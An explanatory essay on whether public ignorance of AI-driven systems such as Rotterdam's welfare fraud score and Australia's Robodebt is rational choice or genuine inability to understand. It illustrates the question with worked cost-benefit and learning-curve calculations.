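# Rational ignorance and the inability to understand complex AI-driven systems

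## What it means to understand an AI-driven system

Welfare offices, banks and police forces use software that learns patterns from old records and applies them to new people, for example to estimate who can repay a loan or to choose whose benefits an inspector should check. An AI-driven system is an institution or procedure in which such software does part of the deciding. Most people who live under these systems know little about them. Economists' standard explanation is rational ignorance, which means that people don't learn about something when the benefit wouldn't justify the time and effort. Philosophers and computer scientists more often argue that people can't understand some of these systems, however hard they try. The two explanations lead to very different advice.

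The welfare office in a hypothetical city of 200,000 people cannot check every household on benefits, so it uses software that gives each claimant a score based on their file. Inspectors visit the households with the highest scores, though almost nobody in the city can explain how the software works.

The city is invented, but Rotterdam used a very similar system from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and analysed the model. It calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, using 315 facts about each person, including age, neighbourhood, language skills and case workers' remarks on physical appearance. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores, and few of those investigated knew that a computer had picked them. Some only had to show bank statements. Investigators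 visited others at home, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Some recipients lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors in a file.

### Three ways of not knowing

Suppose someone asks a resident of the invented city how the welfare office chooses whom to inspect, and the resident has no idea. This answer reveals very little, because quite different histories could have led to it.

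She may know that the scoring system exists and that the city has put a free, readable report about it in the library, but decide that she has better uses for the evening it would take to read. This is rational ignorance, which means not learning something one could learn because the expected personal gain isn't worth the time, effort or money. The idea comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that voters' ignorance of politics is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life" rather than apathy, since one informed vote almost never changes a result. He also pointed out that information is never quite free, even when nobody charges for it, because taking it in uses up time.

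Or the resident may have spent several evenings reading the report, gone to the council meeting and questioned the welfare office, and still be unable to tell whether the system treats people like him fairly. This is inability to understand, which means failing to reach sufficient understanding (defined below) whatever effort one makes in the time available. Someone who has never opened the report may also be in this position, if reading it would not have helped her. She is then both rationally ignorant and unable to understand. Paying her to read the report would remove her reason for not trying but leave her no better informed.

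The third resident has never heard of the scoring system, so she has neither decided against learning about it nor tried and failed to understand it. Unawareness means not knowing that there is something worth learning, and it seems to be normal for automated welfare decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, in which 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars. The question was about the technology in general, so presumably even fewer could name a system in their own town. In the same survey, 59% said they were concerned about this use of AI, so most of the concerned respondents had not heard of it before. Concern is easy to express in a survey and should not be read too closely, but it does count against the idea that these people had looked at the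 subject and found it dull.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman calls this condition radical ignorance. In *"Search" Vs. "Browse"* (2011), he contrasts it with the economists' picture of a person who searches for information and can estimate its value to her in advance. The radically ignorant person cannot make that estimate because she does not know what to look for. In an online debate, Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (2013), Friedman adds that people who think they already know enough are in the same position, and that making information free does not help them. In the city, this would be a man who has heard of the scoring system and assumes that it checks only for undeclared income. Psychologists call his mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, which *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, describes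 as overestimating one's own understanding.

Friedman's opponent in the debate, the legal scholar Ilya Somin, thought this sort of ignorance was the easier one to cure. In Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), he compared it to ignorance about the dangers of smoking, arguing that many people will look for information once they are warned that they are missing something. He is probably right about the woman who has never heard of the scoring system, and a line at the foot of her benefit letter might be enough. But the man who believes he already knows how the system works would learn nothing from the same line.

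Rational ignorance and inability are harder to distinguish, and much writing on the subject does not try. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, discusses "Humphreys opacity", named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which the responsible person cannot survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a useful output. The post explicitly leaves open how much of this opacity comes from the physical world and how much from a mere weighing of costs and benefits. That is reasonable for many purposes, but anyone choosing a remedy mainly needs to know how much each contributes.

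Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that when Humphreys speaks of systems an agent cannot possibly know, he means practical impossibility, which depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. If so, a large enough budget would make it possible to understand some of these systems. This is why the definition of inability needs its last words, "in the time available". Imagine a claimant who has six weeks to appeal against a decision and would need a two-year statistics course to follow the evidence. She is unable to understand the system for the purposes of her appeal. But she could take the course in time for a council election three years away, and if she decides that understanding the same system for that election is not worth it, she is rationally ignorant.

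### Four things one might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether the public understands AI often have different meanings in mind.

| Level | What a resident of the city would know | What reporters learned in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | The welfare office scores claimants by computer | The city had scored recipients this way since 2017 |
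| 2. Purpose and effects | What the office wants from the score, whom it picks out and how often it is right | Parents, young people and women scored higher; by the city's own evaluation the model beat random selection by only 50 percent |
| 3. The particular case | Which facts about one household raised its score | Changing a single trait in a file, such as gender, showed how far that trait moved the score |
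| 4. Computation | The steps from the file to the number | 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and a rule for adding up their results |

*Information That Matters* observes that researchers have no general agreement on what is most important to know about an AI system, or on how to measure whether someone knows it. It makes sense to start from what the understanding is for. A person understands a system well enough if she can judge whether it serves her interests and can object with reasons. She doesn't need to understand the computation.

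A Rotterdam resident who has read the published findings knows that the city used the score to look for welfare fraud, that it rated people with weak Dutch as riskier, and that an outside specialist who looked at its performance called it "essentially random guessing". She can argue at a council meeting that the city should scrap it, and an official would have to answer her. She can do this without having seen any of the 500 decision trees. Reading them all would mean going through up to 4,500 questions and probably wouldn't improve her argument. She has reached the second level of understanding, and she loses very little by never reaching the fourth.

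Even complete knowledge of how a system computes can leave out much of what it does. Lighthouse Reports had the model file, the source code and the training data, which is about as much as anyone could ask for at the level of computation. The reporters could show that the model gave one group higher scores than another. They could not show whether the higher-scoring group committed more fraud, because they had no figures on how accurate the model was for each group. Understanding a system at one of the four levels therefore doesn't guarantee understanding it at another, and a city that publishes its source code still hasn't told its residents what they most need to know, which is what the system does.

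How much a person needs to understand depends on the use. A voter deciding whether the city should score claimants at all needs to know only the system's purpose and effects. A claimant who wants to fight the decision in her own case needs the third level as well. Zednik reaches a similar view from the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. The teller has to know what to type in, and the engineer has to know how the software works inside, but the applicant wants to know the reason for her result, such as that her low income counted against her. It is of little use to her to know how the software represents her income or calculates the score. Zednik writes that making a system transparent to such a person means "looking out" at the world the data describe, rather than in at the workings of the software.

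In Rotterdam, claimants could not even tell whether an algorithm had flagged them. The city paused the system in 2021 after outside auditors found this problem, according to WIRED's reporting, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. People who do not know that a decision was made cannot ask for the reasons behind it. People do seem to want those reasons. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 61% said that information on how an AI system had reached a decision about them would make them more comfortable with the technology, although this does not show that they would read it.

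A fair objection to requiring only knowledge of a system's purpose and effects is that this knowledge can be secondhand. The resident at the council meeting learned the effects from reporters. If the reporters were careless, or the city changed the model afterwards, she would be confidently repeating something false. But nearly everyone's understanding of whether a medicine works is also secondhand. Relying on others is tolerable where someone independent can check their claims, and whether anyone can depends on who is trying to understand the system.

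### Who is supposed to understand

A system is opaque when people cannot see how it reaches its results, and Zednik, following Humphreys, argues that opacity is always relative to someone. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes up the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between systems that are black boxes because they are proprietary and those that are too complicated for any human to understand. Trade secrecy prevents a city's residents from seeing how a proprietary system works, though the supplier's engineers may understand it well, while an extremely complicated system is opaque even to the engineers.

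It helps to distinguish three parties who might understand an AI-driven system: a single citizen, a public, and the specialists who built it. The single citizen has a job, a few free evenings and no right to see the model. A public is the citizens together with the journalists, academics and campaigners who find things out on their behalf. It can understand a system that hardly any of its members could have worked out alone, provided that some of them investigate it and the rest can hear about the findings and have grounds to believe them.

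Rotterdam's public came to understand a good deal about the city's welfare model, but it almost didn't. Lighthouse Reports needed almost two years of records requests and negotiation. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it that degree of access. Even Rotterdam refused to release the training data, then sent it by mistake in the source code of a file of charts. Feathers (2023) draws the lesson in his title, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. Amsterdam was later more open about its own welfare model, Smart Check. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city answered a records request by disclosing several versions of the algorithm, with data on how they had evaluated real applicants. In Rotterdam, the public's main obstacle was lack of access. Once the reporters had the files, they were able to find out whom the model singled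 out, despite its complexity.

Developers do not automatically understand the systems they build. Zednik notes that developers of machine-learning systems can usually see every internal value, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. Lighthouse Reports says that the agencies deploying systems like Rotterdam's "do not necessarily understand" the technology. Rotterdam's code contained a script to test whether the model over-selected people of a given gender, age or district, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Similar internal checks eventually found bias, which the city gives as its reason for suspending the model. It is very unlikely that officials left the script unused because its results would have been beyond human understanding.

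The sentence "people cannot understand the scoring system" has twelve possible meanings, one for each combination of the four levels and three subjects. For Rotterdam, one of these is plainly false, since the public learned a great deal about the system's effects. But it is very likely true that an ordinary claimant with a few weeks to spare could not have followed the computation. Evidence can support or refute the claim only once it specifies a level and a subject.

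Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which officials do not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Paying these officials for the time it takes to learn could fix this lack of understanding if they have merely had no reason to learn. It would not help if they could not understand the systems however long they studied, and the systems themselves would then have to become simpler or slower.

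## Choosing not to learn

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs made his full case that political ignorance is rational. *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Gibbons, retraces the argument. A voter who wants to choose well has to find out what each party proposes, estimate what the proposals would do and work out which politicians caused the problems she cares about. Then she has to analyse and weigh what she has found. This takes many hours, and Downs concluded that a rational voter spends them on something else because one vote counts for so little.

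### What an informed vote is worth

The reasoning comes down to one inequality. A voter who cares only about her own gain should learn if

p × d × B > C

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, d is the increase in her chance of choosing the better side once she has learned, B is what she gains if the better side wins, and C is the cost of learning. The three terms on the left are multiplied because learning benefits her only if her vote decides the outcome, she would not have chosen the better side otherwise, and she gains from that side winning.

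Suppose that the invented city of 200,000 people votes on whether the welfare office should keep its scoring system. These figures are also invented. A resident would need nine hours to read the public report, follow the local coverage and sit through a council meeting. If her time is worth £20 an hour and the bus costs £3, learning costs her £183. The chance that her vote decides the matter is 1 in 100,000. Learning would raise her chance of picking the better side from 70 to 90 percent, so d is 0.2, and she will be £500 better off if that side wins. Her expected gain from learning is 1/100,000 × 0.2 × £500 = £0.001, or a tenth of a penny, which is the value of about a fifth of a second of her time.

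If the better side wins, all 200,000 residents gain £500 each, or £100 million together. One more informed voter is therefore worth £200 to the city, £17 more than the cost of her nine hours reading the report. But she would bear the whole cost and receive only a tenth of a penny of the benefit. Nearly every other resident faces the same choice and sensibly makes the same decision, so hardly anyone studies the system before the city votes on it.

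The £200 is the value of one more informed voter when most of the others know little, so it doesn't imply that everybody should study the system. That would cost the city £36.6 million in time and fares, and after the first few thousand readers the extra knowledge might hardly improve the decision. The city's £17 surplus would also disappear if reading raised her chance of choosing well by 15 percentage points instead of 20. Her private calculation is much less sensitive to the assumptions, since her own gain would be only £1 even if it were a thousand times larger.

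One objection is that a voter can follow a newspaper, a party or a well-informed neighbour instead of doing all this work herself. Gibbons replies that finding out which of these guides is reliable also takes time. This seems only partly right in the city, because five minutes with a neighbour who works at the welfare office might teach her most of what she needs. But even five minutes cost her £1.67, far more than she can expect to gain, and somebody has to have studied the system before she can rely on their opinion.

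Another objection is that some people like to know things. Downs, quoted by Gibbons, accepted that some people obtain information "as an end in itself". Curious residents will read the report, and so will those who feel they owe it to their fellow citizens. Others learn because it is their job, like the reporters who spent almost two years getting hold of Rotterdam's model. Downs's argument therefore implies a small, well-informed minority rather than universal ignorance.

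The result of the inequality is also different for someone the system has already picked out. Suppose a claimant is appealing against the loss of £5,000 a year in benefits. Her appeal doesn't depend on other people's votes, so p is 1. If nine hours of reading raise her chance of winning by 0.2, they are worth £1,000 to her, more than five times what they cost. So although rational ignorance is a good explanation of why most of the city never opens the report, it doesn't explain well why someone about to lose her income would leave it unread.

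### Rationing attention

So far the resident has read for either nine hours or not at all, but real people skim the headlines, half-listen to the radio and read one article out of ten. The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of these in-between cases, which he called rational inattention. In his 2003 version, information can be free and readily available, but a person can take in only a limited amount of it, so she has to decide what to notice and how precisely.

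Sims measured attention in bits, a unit he took from communications engineering. One bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Imagine a resident who starts with no idea which side of the vote is better. To be right with probability q, she has to take in

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. Being right 70 percent of the time takes about 0.12 bits, being right 90 percent of the time takes about 0.53, and certainty takes the full bit. The first 20 percentage points of accuracy cost her 0.12 bits and the next 20 cost 0.41, more than three times as much. A person with many other things to think about will therefore often stop at a rough idea. She goes on only as long as a little more attention is worth more here than it would be elsewhere.

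With this kind of rationing, most residents would know something about the scoring system, probably the facts that are easiest to learn, such as that it exists and that someone on the council dislikes it. They would look more closely when more depended on it. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who defends rational ignorance, makes the same point about films in his reply to Jeffrey Friedman in Cato Unbound. He called *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, because nothing depended on his opinion. He would study the matter much more carefully if he alone had to award the Oscar for best picture.

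The theory measures how much information people take in, but not how hard it is to extract from a document, a gap that matters for software and official documents. A clear two-page summary and a 300-page technical annex could both supply the same 0.41 bits about how to vote, though the first takes a few minutes to read and the second takes weeks. Counting bits therefore helps explain how people divide their attention among subjects, but is much less useful for explaining why they fail to understand a particular document.

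### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was far simpler than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. The overview of its findings in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) describes how the scheme worked.

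Recipients had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, reported annual earnings to the tax office. The welfare department's software compared the two records and asked recipients to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had given, which was often the whole year. In that case, *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains, the software divided the annual earnings by 26. Wherever this average was more than a recipient was allowed to earn on full benefit, the department claimed it had overpaid her.

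A small calculation, using invented benefit rules that are simpler than Australia's, shows what goes wrong. A student benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Students can earn $300 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in all. In January she leaves her job to study, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year and earns nothing.

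| Each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 ($26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Earnings above the $300 limit | $0 | $700 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $350 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $150 |
| "Overpayment" after 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

The woman declared everything correctly and received exactly what she was entitled to, yet the software calculates that she owes $4,550. With the 10 percent penalty the department added to such debts, the bill comes to $5,005.

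Irregular work can have the same effect. Under these rules, someone who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose the whole $500 benefit in the first fortnight and none of it in the second. Averaging treats this as $1,000 in each fortnight and takes $350 off each payment, which creates a false debt of $200 every four weeks. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings never change. Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and reported, in an article republished by Austaxpolicy, that among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and around 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit had stable income throughout the year.

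Nobody needs training to follow this. Like the woman in the example, Deanna Amato had worked full time for half a year and then gone back to study. Her court case forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. She told the Commission that "it was really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year". Terry Dwyer, a former government adviser on tax and income security, commented under Whiteford's article that fifteen minutes reading the legislation would have been enough to see the mistake.

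The stakes were high enough to make learning worthwhile. The department claimed just over $3,200 from Amato, and many other debts also ran to thousands of dollars. But a recipient who understood the flaw perfectly still had to disprove her debt. Whiteford points out that the law put the burden of proof on the government, but Robodebt shifted it to the recipient. She needed records of her fortnightly earnings, sometimes from as long as five years earlier, though the department's own website had said that people only needed to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. Whiteford reports that many people paid, partly because they couldn't get their old wage records. When Amato went to court, the department asked her employers for the figures itself, and her debt fell to $1.48.

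The department also hid what it was doing. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. Many recipients went online and confirmed their yearly income figure because it was correct, and the department did not warn them that it would use their answer to average their earnings. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to make people respond online. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. One of them, the law professor Terry Carney, gave five such rulings between April and September 2017. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department corrected the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income.

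Some people could not object because they did not know about the debt. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were often years out of date, and when they didn't answer, it averaged their income. In its 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of the people it wrote to made contact. Amato found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund of around $1,700.

Once people did know, they worked out the problem quickly. The full online system started in September 2016, and by that December newspapers and social media were full of reports of debts that were plainly wrong. In the same month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining the errors that averaging was causing. Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department in charge of welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.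 The government still went on raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The public had understood the main flaw for almost three years before the government stopped the practice, so better public understanding would not have been enough to stop the scheme.

Low returns probably did keep some other Australians from learning how the software calculated debts. A taxpayer who had never claimed a benefit had little to gain from knowing. The same may be true of a recipient with a $50 debt who would have needed a weekend to find five-year-old payslips. In her case, though, the hard part was proving the department wrong, a task the department had given her. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings of this kind, and that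 departments open their automated rules to independent experts.

### Do people choose to be ignorant?

Downs's argument assumes that people have some sense of how little one vote counts. Friedman, the political theorist who calls unawareness radical ignorance, thinks most of them have never considered it. In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, he cites one survey in which 70 percent of American voters said their vote "really matters", and another in which 89 percent said influencing government policy was an important reason they had voted. In any class he taught, at most one or two students had heard that a single vote might not be decisive. People can't have decided against learning for a reason that has never occurred to them. Friedman adds that if they did know their votes were useless, they would stay home on election day.

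Somin answers in Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* that a vote's chance of deciding an election is very low but not zero. Voting takes much less time than learning, so someone who cares a little about other people may reasonably vote without studying the issues. The city's figures show how this could work. Suppose the resident values a pound in a neighbour's pocket at 5 pence in her own, and a coin toss would settle a tied vote. She has a 70 percent chance of picking the better side without any reading, so her vote is worth £200 to the city and about £10 to her. Reading the report first would add the same amounts again. A quarter of an hour at the polling station costs her £5, while nine hours of study cost £183. She therefore votes without reading the report and can truthfully tell a pollster that her vote matters.

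This reply explains how people could vote and still be rationally ignorant, but it doesn't show that they are. Somin concedes that very few voters know the odds, but says most sense that the odds are low. He compares this to trade, in which people exploited comparative advantage long before economists named it. The comparison is plausible, but traders could see their profits. Voters get no such feedback, and election campaigns tell them that each vote counts.

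Friedman's second argument is that voters who believe they know enough are not deliberately leaving themselves underinformed. Someone who thought she knew too little to choose would toss a coin in the voting booth, and hardly anyone does that in major elections. In a Pew poll four months before the 2012 presidential election, 90 percent of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69 percent said so about Mitt Romney.

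Downs and Friedman disagree about which part of the inequality is small. Downs thinks it is p, the chance that the vote decides. Friedman's voter may think p is quite large, but she puts d close to zero because she expects that further reading wouldn't change her opinion. She can't correct this estimate without knowing what she has missed. Having a bigger say should make people study harder if Downs is right, but should make little difference by itself if Friedman is.

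Somin argues that an ordinary voter would surely start reading if she learned that she would sit on a small committee that picks the next president. Friedman agrees in Cato Unbound that she would probably prepare, but thinks she would do so to justify herself to the other members. Somin points out that jurors may vote without explaining why, and that people research a car or a laptop before buying it even though they don't have to persuade anybody. Somin's argument is more convincing. If a voter said she knew enough but starts studying as soon as her choice matters more, she must have meant that she knew enough for a choice that hardly mattered.

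Somin's favourite evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2010 two-thirds of Americans did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, though most of them called the economy the most important issue in the election. Somin argues that everyone must have seen that this fact was relevant, so those who didn't know it must have chosen not to look it up. But someone who is certain that the economy has shrunk sees no reason to look it up. The figure supports Somin only if most of the two-thirds knew that they didn't know. He does not say how many answered "don't know" and how many confidently gave the wrong answer.

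Americans' knowledge of politics has barely improved in decades, despite more schooling and the internet, and both men claim this as support. Friedman says that if ignorance came from weighing costs against benefits, easier access to information should have reduced it. The city's figures suggest otherwise, because learning costs the resident £183 and brings her a tenth of a penny. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 183,000 before learning was worthwhile, and the internet has not made her read any faster. Somin says that people who had merely overlooked useful information should have come across it by now, as they have when they shop. Friedman can reply that people who feel sure of their politics don't look for more information, however much is available.

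Antonin Scalia, a conservative judge on the US Supreme Court, said that he had stopped reading the liberal *Washington Post* because it upset him every morning. Somin took this as a case of avoiding information that might hurt, while Friedman thought that Scalia found the paper's views too wrong to take seriously. Scalia's decision to cancel the paper fits both theories, so it doesn't show which is right.

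Gibbons argues that the quarrel is mistaken because both explanations can be true. Downs defined a rational person as someone who can rank her options consistently and always takes the one she ranks highest. This definition doesn't require her to know the odds of casting a decisive vote. She may avoid politics because it makes her anxious, she distrusts the available sources or she would rather do something else. Her ignorance is rational as long as she could have learned and preferred not to. Gibbons suggests that much ignorance of basic facts that people regularly hear mentioned is rational in this sense. Radical ignorance covers subjects that most people have never heard of, such as the philosophical debate about how much unowned land a person may claim. He admits that this division is a conjecture and that only evidence can settle how common each kind is.

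He then argues that the same ignorance can be both rational and radical. Psychologists have found that people respond to incentives without being conscious of it, so someone might ignore a subject because learning about it would bring her no benefit, and never notice that she is ignoring it. Her ignorance would be rational because the incentives produced it and radical because she is unaware of it.

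The first half of this is convincing. The city's residents surely include some who have decided not to read the report and others who have never heard of it. The second half is hard to test, since one can say of any unaware person that her mind was saving her the effort without her noticing. It has content only if she would have found out by herself had more been at stake for her.

In Rotterdam and Australia, many people remained ignorant even though they had a great deal to gain from learning. Few of the recipients whom Rotterdam investigated knew that a computer had selected them, though they could lose their benefits as a result. Former recipients in Australia were recorded as owing thousands of dollars, and many first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Their ignorance was radical but not rational, because they had no hint that they could have responded to, even unconsciously. Gibbons's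 claim is more believable for the man who has heard of the scoring system and assumes that it checks only for undeclared income. If his own benefit were at risk, he would probably begin to wonder whether he was right. The Rotterdam and Australian cases are only a rough check on the claim, since people with more at stake also faced more secrecy. Experiments that pay participants for correct answers can change the stakes while keeping everything else the same.

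Gibbons thinks that, for reducing ignorance, the complexity of the facts matters more than whether the ignorance is rational or radical. An offer of money can get people to learn simple facts in either case, because the offer also reveals that there is something to learn. The averaging behind Robodebt was simple, and a recipient could have grasped it from one honest paragraph in her debt notice. With complex facts, people may try hard and still fail. Gibbons compares them to someone promised a fortune for playing the drums as well as the famously skilled Tomas Haake. The money would be a good reason to practise, but she might never become that good.

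## Being unable to understand despite effort

Someone who takes up the drums usually improves quickly at first and more slowly later. She may level off far below a drummer like Tomas Haake, after which more practice makes hardly any difference. Learning about a scoring system can go the same way. A person's learning ceiling is the most she could understand with unlimited effort. Paying her to study the system can only work if that ceiling is high enough.

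### A learning curve

A simple formula describes this kind of learning:

U(h) = M(1 − e^(−h/k))

Here U is how much a person understands after h hours of study, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the most she can reach. A larger constant k means slower learning, and e is about 2.718. If k is 10, each hour closes roughly a tenth of the gap between her current understanding and M. Suppose that 0.6 is enough for her to judge the system and object with reasons. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and a single score can't capture the different things one might understand about a system.

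In the invented city, the claimant appealing against the loss of her benefits stood to gain £1,000 from being well prepared, and her time was worth £20 an hour. Whether she should study depends heavily on how much she could ever understand.

| Ceiling (M) | Hours needed to reach 0.6 | Cost of her time | Worth it for £1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | £183 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 41 | £822 | Yes |
| 0.601 | 64 | £1,280 | No |
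| 0.55 | No number is enough | No limit | No |

A claimant with a ceiling of 0.601 could understand the system, but the study would cost her £280 more than it is worth. She is rationally ignorant, and a payment of £300 would make studying worthwhile. No payment would enable a claimant with a ceiling of 0.599 to understand the system, although after 64 hours of study the two would hardly differ, having reached 0.600 and 0.598. The hours needed grow without limit as the ceiling falls towards 0.6, so learning stops being worthwhile some way before it becomes impossible. The distinction between rational ignorance and inability therefore matters little when the ceiling is close to 0.6. It matters a great deal for someone with a ceiling of 0.55, because money spent on her studies will never get her to 0.6.

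A deadline can make a claimant unable to understand a system that she could have understood with more time. If she has six weeks to appeal and can study for at most five hours a week, she has 30 hours. With a ceiling of 0.61, she would reach only 0.58 in that time, although 41 hours would have been enough to reach the 0.6 she needs. She is therefore unable to understand the system if M(1 − e^(−T/k)) is below 0.6, where T is the most hours she could study before she needs the knowledge. If the value is at least 0.6 and she doesn't study because the gain is too small, she is rationally ignorant. T has to include any hours that paid leave from work would free up, because otherwise a lack of money would be mistaken for a lack of ability.

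Frequent changes limit her understanding much as a short deadline does. Suppose M is 1, but the city replaces its system after every two hours of her study and she has to start again. She never gets beyond 0.18, however long she studies. This assumption is harsh because some knowledge normally survives an update. If half of it survives each time, she levels off at about 0.31. She reaches 0.6 only if about 85 percent or more survives.

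People can be unable to understand a system because it is too complex, opaque or fast. Complexity slows learning and can limit how much a person is able to understand, however long they study. Opacity mostly has the second effect, while speed reduces the time available for learning.

### Interacting parts

A system is hard to understand when its parts affect one another. If the city's software adds 5 points to a claimant's score for living alone and 3 for having moved house recently, a claimant who asks whether living alone counts against her can get a one-word answer. Suppose instead that living alone adds 5 points for people under 30 and takes off 2 for everyone else, unless they have moved recently, in which case it adds 4. The answer now depends on her age and whether she has moved recently, and every further fact that matters makes it longer.

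Ten numbers can fully describe a system that adds separate points for each of ten yes-or-no facts. If every fact can change the effect of all the others, a full description may need a number for each of 1,024 combinations. The 315 facts in Rotterdam's model make 49,455 pairs. The model's decision trees were too small to use all these pairs, but a reader would have to go through the trees to find out which ones they used.

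The limits of working memory make this worse. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and psychologists often put its capacity at around four separate items. A claimant can picture how her age and living alone interact, but she would struggle to do the same with nine facts. Training helps because experts learn to treat a familiar pattern as one item, as chess players do with a well-known opening. Written notes also help, but less than one might hope. They can store thousands of interactions, but she can still think about only a few at once, so she may check every page without understanding how they fit together.

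A group can divide the work of understanding a system if its parts make sense separately. For example, one mechanic can master a car's brakes and another its radio. But when the effect of each part depends on the others, someone has to combine the specialists' findings, and that person has the same limited working memory as everyone else.

Reporters could find out whom Rotterdam's model singled out despite this kind of complexity, because they could compare the scores. The complexity is a bigger obstacle for a claimant who wants to know what counted against her. Changing nine of her traits one at a time takes nine tests, but if the traits interact, trying every combination of changes takes 511.

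### Opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. Companies and governments may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which people use it. Burrell describes this last form as a mismatch between software that adjusts a huge number of variables at once and people, who reason about a few things at a time and look for meaning in them.

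A spam filter can illustrate the mismatch between how people reason and how a model classifies. A person recognises a fraudulent email because a stranger is offering her money and asking for her bank details. A filter may instead add up thousands of small weights, one for each word, and some of the most heavily weighted words may be as ordinary as "visit" or "our". Someone could read every weight and still not find anything she would consider a reason for flagging the email.

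Study alone can overcome only a lack of training, and even that may take longer than a claimant has before her appeal. It can't overcome secrecy. A Rotterdam claimant couldn't have read a model that the city had not released, however hard she worked. Other kinds of effort can overcome secrecy, such as the reporters' two years of records requests, and a court or a parliament could remove it in a day. In the formula, secrecy is a low ceiling that somebody else has set and could raise.

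Researchers can only partly overcome this mismatch. They can build tools that summarise what a model does in familiar terms, but a summary short enough to follow has to leave things out, and the omitted parts may have decided a particular case. Secrecy also makes it hard to know how serious the mismatch is. Until Rotterdam released its files, outsiders could not tell whether the model was beyond human understanding or just kept secret.

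Some opacity may be permanent. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. A modern weather simulation is an example because it performs more calculations in a second than a person could check in a lifetime. The same simulation might not be essentially opaque to a creature that could calculate a trillion times faster than a person.

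The word "all" makes this condition very easy to meet. Nobody can follow every calculation behind a forecast, but a farmer can compare last month's forecasts with last month's weather and learn when to distrust them. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits a ceiling that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. People may have a ceiling well above 0.6 even for an essentially opaque system. They are unable to understand it only if they can't know something they need in order to judge it or object to it.

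### Too fast to follow

A system that follows a simple rule can also do damage before anyone understands what is happening. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash together. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to one large sale made when traders were already nervous.

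At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have managed the sale by hand, but it chose a program that kept its selling at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

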